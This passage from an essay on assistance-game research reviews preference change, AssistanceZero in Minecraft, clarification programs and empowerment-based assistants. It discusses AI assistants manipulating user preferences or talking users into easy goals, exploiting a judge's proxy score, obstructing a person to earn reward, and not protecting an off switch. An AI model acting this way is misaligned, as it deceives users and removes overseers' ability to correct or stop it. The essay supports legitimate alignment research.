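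Proponents of assistance games can fairly count this work as a success for formal modelling. Derek's case refutes the plausible claim that a system serving a person's initial preferences will have no reason to change her, and the model makes the refutation exact. Other approaches face the same problem, because any system that deals with people for long enough will affect what they want. Developers who leave this out of their model still train the system on somebody's evaluations at some particular time.

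Critics nevertheless have the stronger case that this is not an ordinary relaxation. When researchers made the person's choices noisy or feedback burdensome to give, the assistant still had the same θ and only needed a better way to serve it. When the assistant can change θ, researchers have to decide which θ it should serve. Russell's first principle, to satisfy human preferences, doesn't settle which. Nor would it help to reply, as he could, that preferences cover complete futures and so the sceptical Bob already prefers not to become a conspiracy theorist, because the converted Bob's preferences also cover complete futures and favour conversion.

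Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. They are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it, and they think assistants might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. That is a reasonable aim for a designer, but it is much weaker than the theorem Russell hopes for, which compares a machine's behaviour with the best achievable value for humans. In Bob's ten rounds, the best achievable value is 100 by his ordinary preferences and 1,000 by those of a conspiracy theorist. The policy that is best by one set of preferences scores −1,000 by the other.

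## Whether the approach can be built with learned systems

Even if researchers had an accurate model of the person and had settled whose preferences should count, someone would still have to build an assistant that keeps track of what the person might want and takes its uncertainty about this into account when it acts. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks trained on huge numbers of examples, and they reason in whatever way the training produces, because developers do not write out the reasoning themselves.

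### The program that training finds

Rohin Shah considers assistance games a great framework but doesn't work on them, mainly because training may not produce a system that reasons as the framework requires. He describes training as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the training examples. The intelligence is in the program the search finds, so that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn by observing them. But training constrains only the program's behavior on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and some of them do not reason like a player in an assistance game. Shah would be keen on the approach if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search algorithms.

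For example, suppose a developer trains an office assistant to ask a question whenever a request is ambiguous. One program estimates what the person wants and asks if the estimate is too vague. Another asks whenever a request mentions neither paperclips nor staples. If the ambiguous requests in the training set are exactly the ones that omit both words, both programs score perfectly. Then someone writes, "Clear the storeroom and fill it with paperclips." The first program asks what to do with the files in the storeroom. The second throws them out without asking, because the request mentions paperclips.

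Shah adds that anyone who tries to solve this problem rediscovers much of what other alignment researchers already work on. If he is right, the solution to an assistance game describes how a network should behave, and developers need other methods to make sure it does.

Writing the beliefs in by hand has its own difficulty. In a 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that the inference methods of the time could not track the uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need. He called for heavy investment in estimating uncertainty, especially about what people value.

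Ordinary training does not seem to supply this uncertainty. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, describe a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model assumes a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failure, the model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the boardroom tone. Given the same information in different orders, two Gemini 2.5 models, now well behind the frontier, succeeded 43% and 46% of the time when the ambiguous request came first, and 50% and 55% when the clarification came first. Nobody had trained these models to play an assistance game, so the result is weak evidence about what such training could achieve.

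### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, trained a network to play an assistance game. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house out of blocks on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

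PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed at this. An untrained assistant places most blocks incorrectly, so it first learned that building loses points and ended up building almost nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its network makes four predictions: which actions look promising, how much reward will follow, which type of block belongs at each location in the finished house, and what the person will do next. To choose an action, the assistant searches a tree of possible continuations, at each step sampling a likely action for the person and averaging the reward over the houses the network predicts she may want. During training, the network learns to suggest the actions this search selects and to predict the real house and the person's real moves, so it doesn't have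 to infer what she wants from the reward alone.

The training also requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. The real people finished 42% of a house in five minutes. Two models that simply maximized reward, one with noise that makes it approximately Boltzmann rational, finished 96% and 97%, and the assistants trained with them did worst. A model that only imitated the recordings finished 17% because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that searches for rewarding moves but favours those a real person would be likely to make, and it finished 44%.

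The table gives results for houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
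| Imitation and search | Predicts the person's next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and search | Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant that predicts the next move resembles a code-completion tool, and the one that imitates a helper resembles a chatbot after the first stage of fine-tuning. The researchers had only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, so the imitator had little to learn from. They did not test the full method behind most chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because a single move in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge.

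Sixteen people then built a house in four conditions, in random order: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated the helpfulness of the imitator 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

### What the Minecraft assistant does not test

The experiment replaces the rational person with a model learned from data but keeps most of the other CIRL assumptions. The target house never changes. The person can see its blueprint and the assistant can't, but both see everything else and receive the same reward. The assistant's prior is also close to correct, because the test houses come from the same collection as the training houses.

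To make the PPO assistant build more, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself, instead of using the reward it shares with the person. They warn that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

The experiment does not test deference, because the person cannot switch the assistant off or veto its next move. Players can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The person can still correct the assistant. In one session it built the walls too high, and after she broke one block it removed the others. This shows the assistant learning from correction, but it had no reason to resist. A harder test would use an assistant that had a wrong model of her habits and was confident in the wrong blueprint.

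AssistanceZero partly avoids Shah's objection because its designers wrote the search and know how it combines predictions with rewards. But when they turned the search off after training and let the network choose actions directly, it did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. Its explicit predictions about the house then played no direct part in choosing its actions. The score doesn't show whether the network was still comparing possible houses or had learned rules of thumb that work on houses of this kind.

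The network's predictions also tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalized it for departing from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant did about 25% of the building with the penalty and 18% without it, although the margins of error overlap.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a person with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have an incentive to ask questions, and less incentive to fool the simulated person, since the judge would be given the actual task. But the assistant would still be optimizing the judge's score, a proxy like the ones current models exploit.

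### Keeping the beliefs outside the network

Developers could instead leave the language model as it is and write the assistance-game reasoning around it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that runs on each user request. The program uses a language model to list possible meanings of the request and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it would do with those answers. It asks a question only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking, as in the hotel example.

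They tested the program on simulated cooking tasks in which a user has unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. For users unlike any in its examples, the program satisfied 56% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the program asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because the extra reasoning went toward improving the answer instead of checking whether they had interpreted the question correctly.

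The program addresses part of Shah's objection, since anyone can read its guesses and decision rule. But language models still supply the guesses, the weights, the simulated answers and the estimated rewards. If the right interpretation is not among the guesses (five in the question-answering test), the program has the same problem as an assistant whose prior excludes the truth. The experiments also used simulated users, although the program's internal model of them differed from the simulator.

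Ma, Qu and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, also use language models to track what a user wants in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), but they drop the fixed θ. In their example, someone asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, then adds "no dairy". The assistant keeps a changing set of goals in plain language, and a language model judges which candidate sets are likelier by comparing them in pairs. Tracking goals explicitly improved results in shopping, household and coding tasks, but they make "no claims of optimality or convergence".

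Their formal model defines reward as the number of the user's current goals that the assistant satisfies. An assistant that maximized this number could gain by talking the user into extra goals that are easy to satisfy, much as the assistant in Bob's case gained by converting him. The method they built does not maximize this number directly.

### Games that one action can settle

Both programs only approximate the solution to an assistance game. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a four-step method to look for games that an assistant can solve exactly and quickly.

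1. Imagine a person who acts as if she were alone.
2. Imagine a literal assistant that expects such a person and occasionally makes a mistake in its reply.
3. For each possible goal, work out what a person would do if she knew she was dealing with that literal assistant.
4. Interpret the real person's action as though she had reasoned as in step 3.

They prove that going through these steps once gives an optimal pair of policies if two conditions hold. Every goal must have at least one action that signals it and no other goal, and signalling must not leave the person worse off. The algorithm checks both conditions and takes about as much computation as planning for a known goal.

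The first condition is very restrictive because it rules out any game with more possible goals than the person has actions. In Minecraft, the person has about 20,000 actions, many of them unavailable at any moment, while the goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The test of the method used two shapes and two moves, and involved no human participants.

The method also relies entirely on people choosing actions to inform the assistant. In the block-building task, suppose the assistant gives shape A a 20% chance and the person then puts her block at the side, which is the signal for A. A literal assistant's belief in A rises to 33% at most. The new assistant's belief depends on how reliably it expects her to signal, which is set by her β. Under the paper's formulas, with the literal assistant's β set to 1, the new assistant's belief reaches only 31% if her β is 1, but 71% if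 it is 5 and 95% if it is 10.

Even a perfectly rational person has a reason to send this signal only because she imagines the literal assistant making mistakes. If that assistant always followed its best guess, it would build shape B whatever she did, and she would have no reason to prefer either move. People may well adopt the convention if someone explains it, but they probably would not arrive at it through this reasoning. In Milli and Dragan's data, even people who were trying to teach did not signal as the theory predicts.

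### Helping without learning what the person wants

Another way to avoid the difficulty of inferring preferences is to train the assistant on an objective that doesn't depend on them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) describes an assistant trained to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions affect what happens later. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between her current action and a future state of the world, or how much one can learn about that state by knowing the action.

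Suppose a person chooses between two doors, each half the time. If both lead to the same room, her choice gives no information about where she will end up, so her empowerment is 0 bits. If an assistant clears the way to a different room behind one door, her empowerment rises to 1 bit, and the assistant has helped her without knowing which room she wants.

Myers and colleagues train a network to estimate this quantity and use the estimate as the assistant's reward. They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with simulated partners that imitate human players. In one cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91. An assistant that inferred the partner's reward scored 39, which was worse than the 69 scored by one that acted at random.

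The method needs no human model, but the theorem that justifies it assumes one. Myers and colleagues prove that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward if she is Boltzmann rational, all goals are equally likely in a certain sense, and the assistant looks far enough ahead. They acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. For example, a couple who have a child will have fewer options for their holidays, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one for that reason.

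It is also unclear whether such an assistant would protect an off switch. The version of empowerment that Myers and colleagues use counts what the person actually does, not what she could do. If she presses the switch 1% of the time, it adds at most about 0.08 bits to her measured empowerment. A second door can add as much as 1 bit, so an assistant could prefer giving her that over a working switch. Increasing one person's options may also come at other people's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that an assistant can reduce a simulated bystander's influence by helping its user.

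The idea has since worked with real programmers. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

Ellis and colleagues call empowerment methods a special case of assistance games, in which empowerment stands in for the person's unknown reward. This is mathematically correct, but the assistant no longer learns what the person wants, so Russell's second and third principles play no role. The success of these methods supports the goal of building assistants that leave decisions to people more than it supports Russell's explanation of why assistants would do so.

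### Why so few developers use it

Lawrence Chan, who began the paper about people learning their own tastes as a Berkeley intern in 2017, said in 2026 that he thinks nobody in AI safety has really built on it, mainly because assistance games and similar formalisms never caught on. By 2022 the default was to train a reward model on people's preferences between outputs and then use reinforcement learning to make a network score well on it. This was much cruder than what Chan and his co-authors had proposed. It has no person acting alongside the AI, and it doesn't represent people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

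Chan gives two explanations. The formalisms were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and he thinks they were not very fruitful as theory either. His own project illustrates the first. In CIRL the assistant has to track a probability distribution over θ, but in his version it had to track a distribution over the person's changing beliefs about her tastes. The standard solvers of the time handled such complicated beliefs very poorly, so he trained a recurrent network with PPO instead. That worked for a few simple options, but PPO barely helped in Minecraft.

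Low uptake is good evidence that the approach has taken a lot of resources and been awkward to use. It counts against claims that particular algorithms are practical, and it means that few people have looked for flaws in the approach at scale. Low uptake also makes "later work can relax this" a weaker promise, because somebody has to do the later work, and AssistanceZero did not appear until nine years after CIRL.

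Low uptake does not show that the diagnosis or the theorems are wrong, because developers had good commercial reasons to choose RLHF whether or not a system trained that way would accept being switched off. They could apply it to language models they already had, using only people's ratings of finished answers. Uptake also depends on what counts as an assistance game. Ellis and colleagues treat learning from human preferences as a special case in which the person acts only to provide information about the reward. By that definition the approach is in use almost everywhere, but without the part that matters most to Russell, a system that remains uncertain and keeps learning what people want while it is running.

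Chan's second explanation is more damaging, because it would apply even with unlimited computing power. Ma and colleagues offer the partial reply that the framework predicts many of the failures of today's language models, such as settling too early on one interpretation of a request. But other researchers had already observed that failure, so by Lakatos's standard the framework only explains it after the fact. AssistanceZero and the program by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues are better evidence of progress, since each succeeded at tasks where earlier methods had done badly. That progress is in helpfulness, though, and neither system is guaranteed to let people stop it.
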